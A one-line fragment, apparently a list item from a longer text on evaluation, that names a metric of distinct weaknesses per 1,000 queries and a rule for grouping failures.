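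- the number of distinct weaknesses per 1,000 queries, and the rule for grouping failures.
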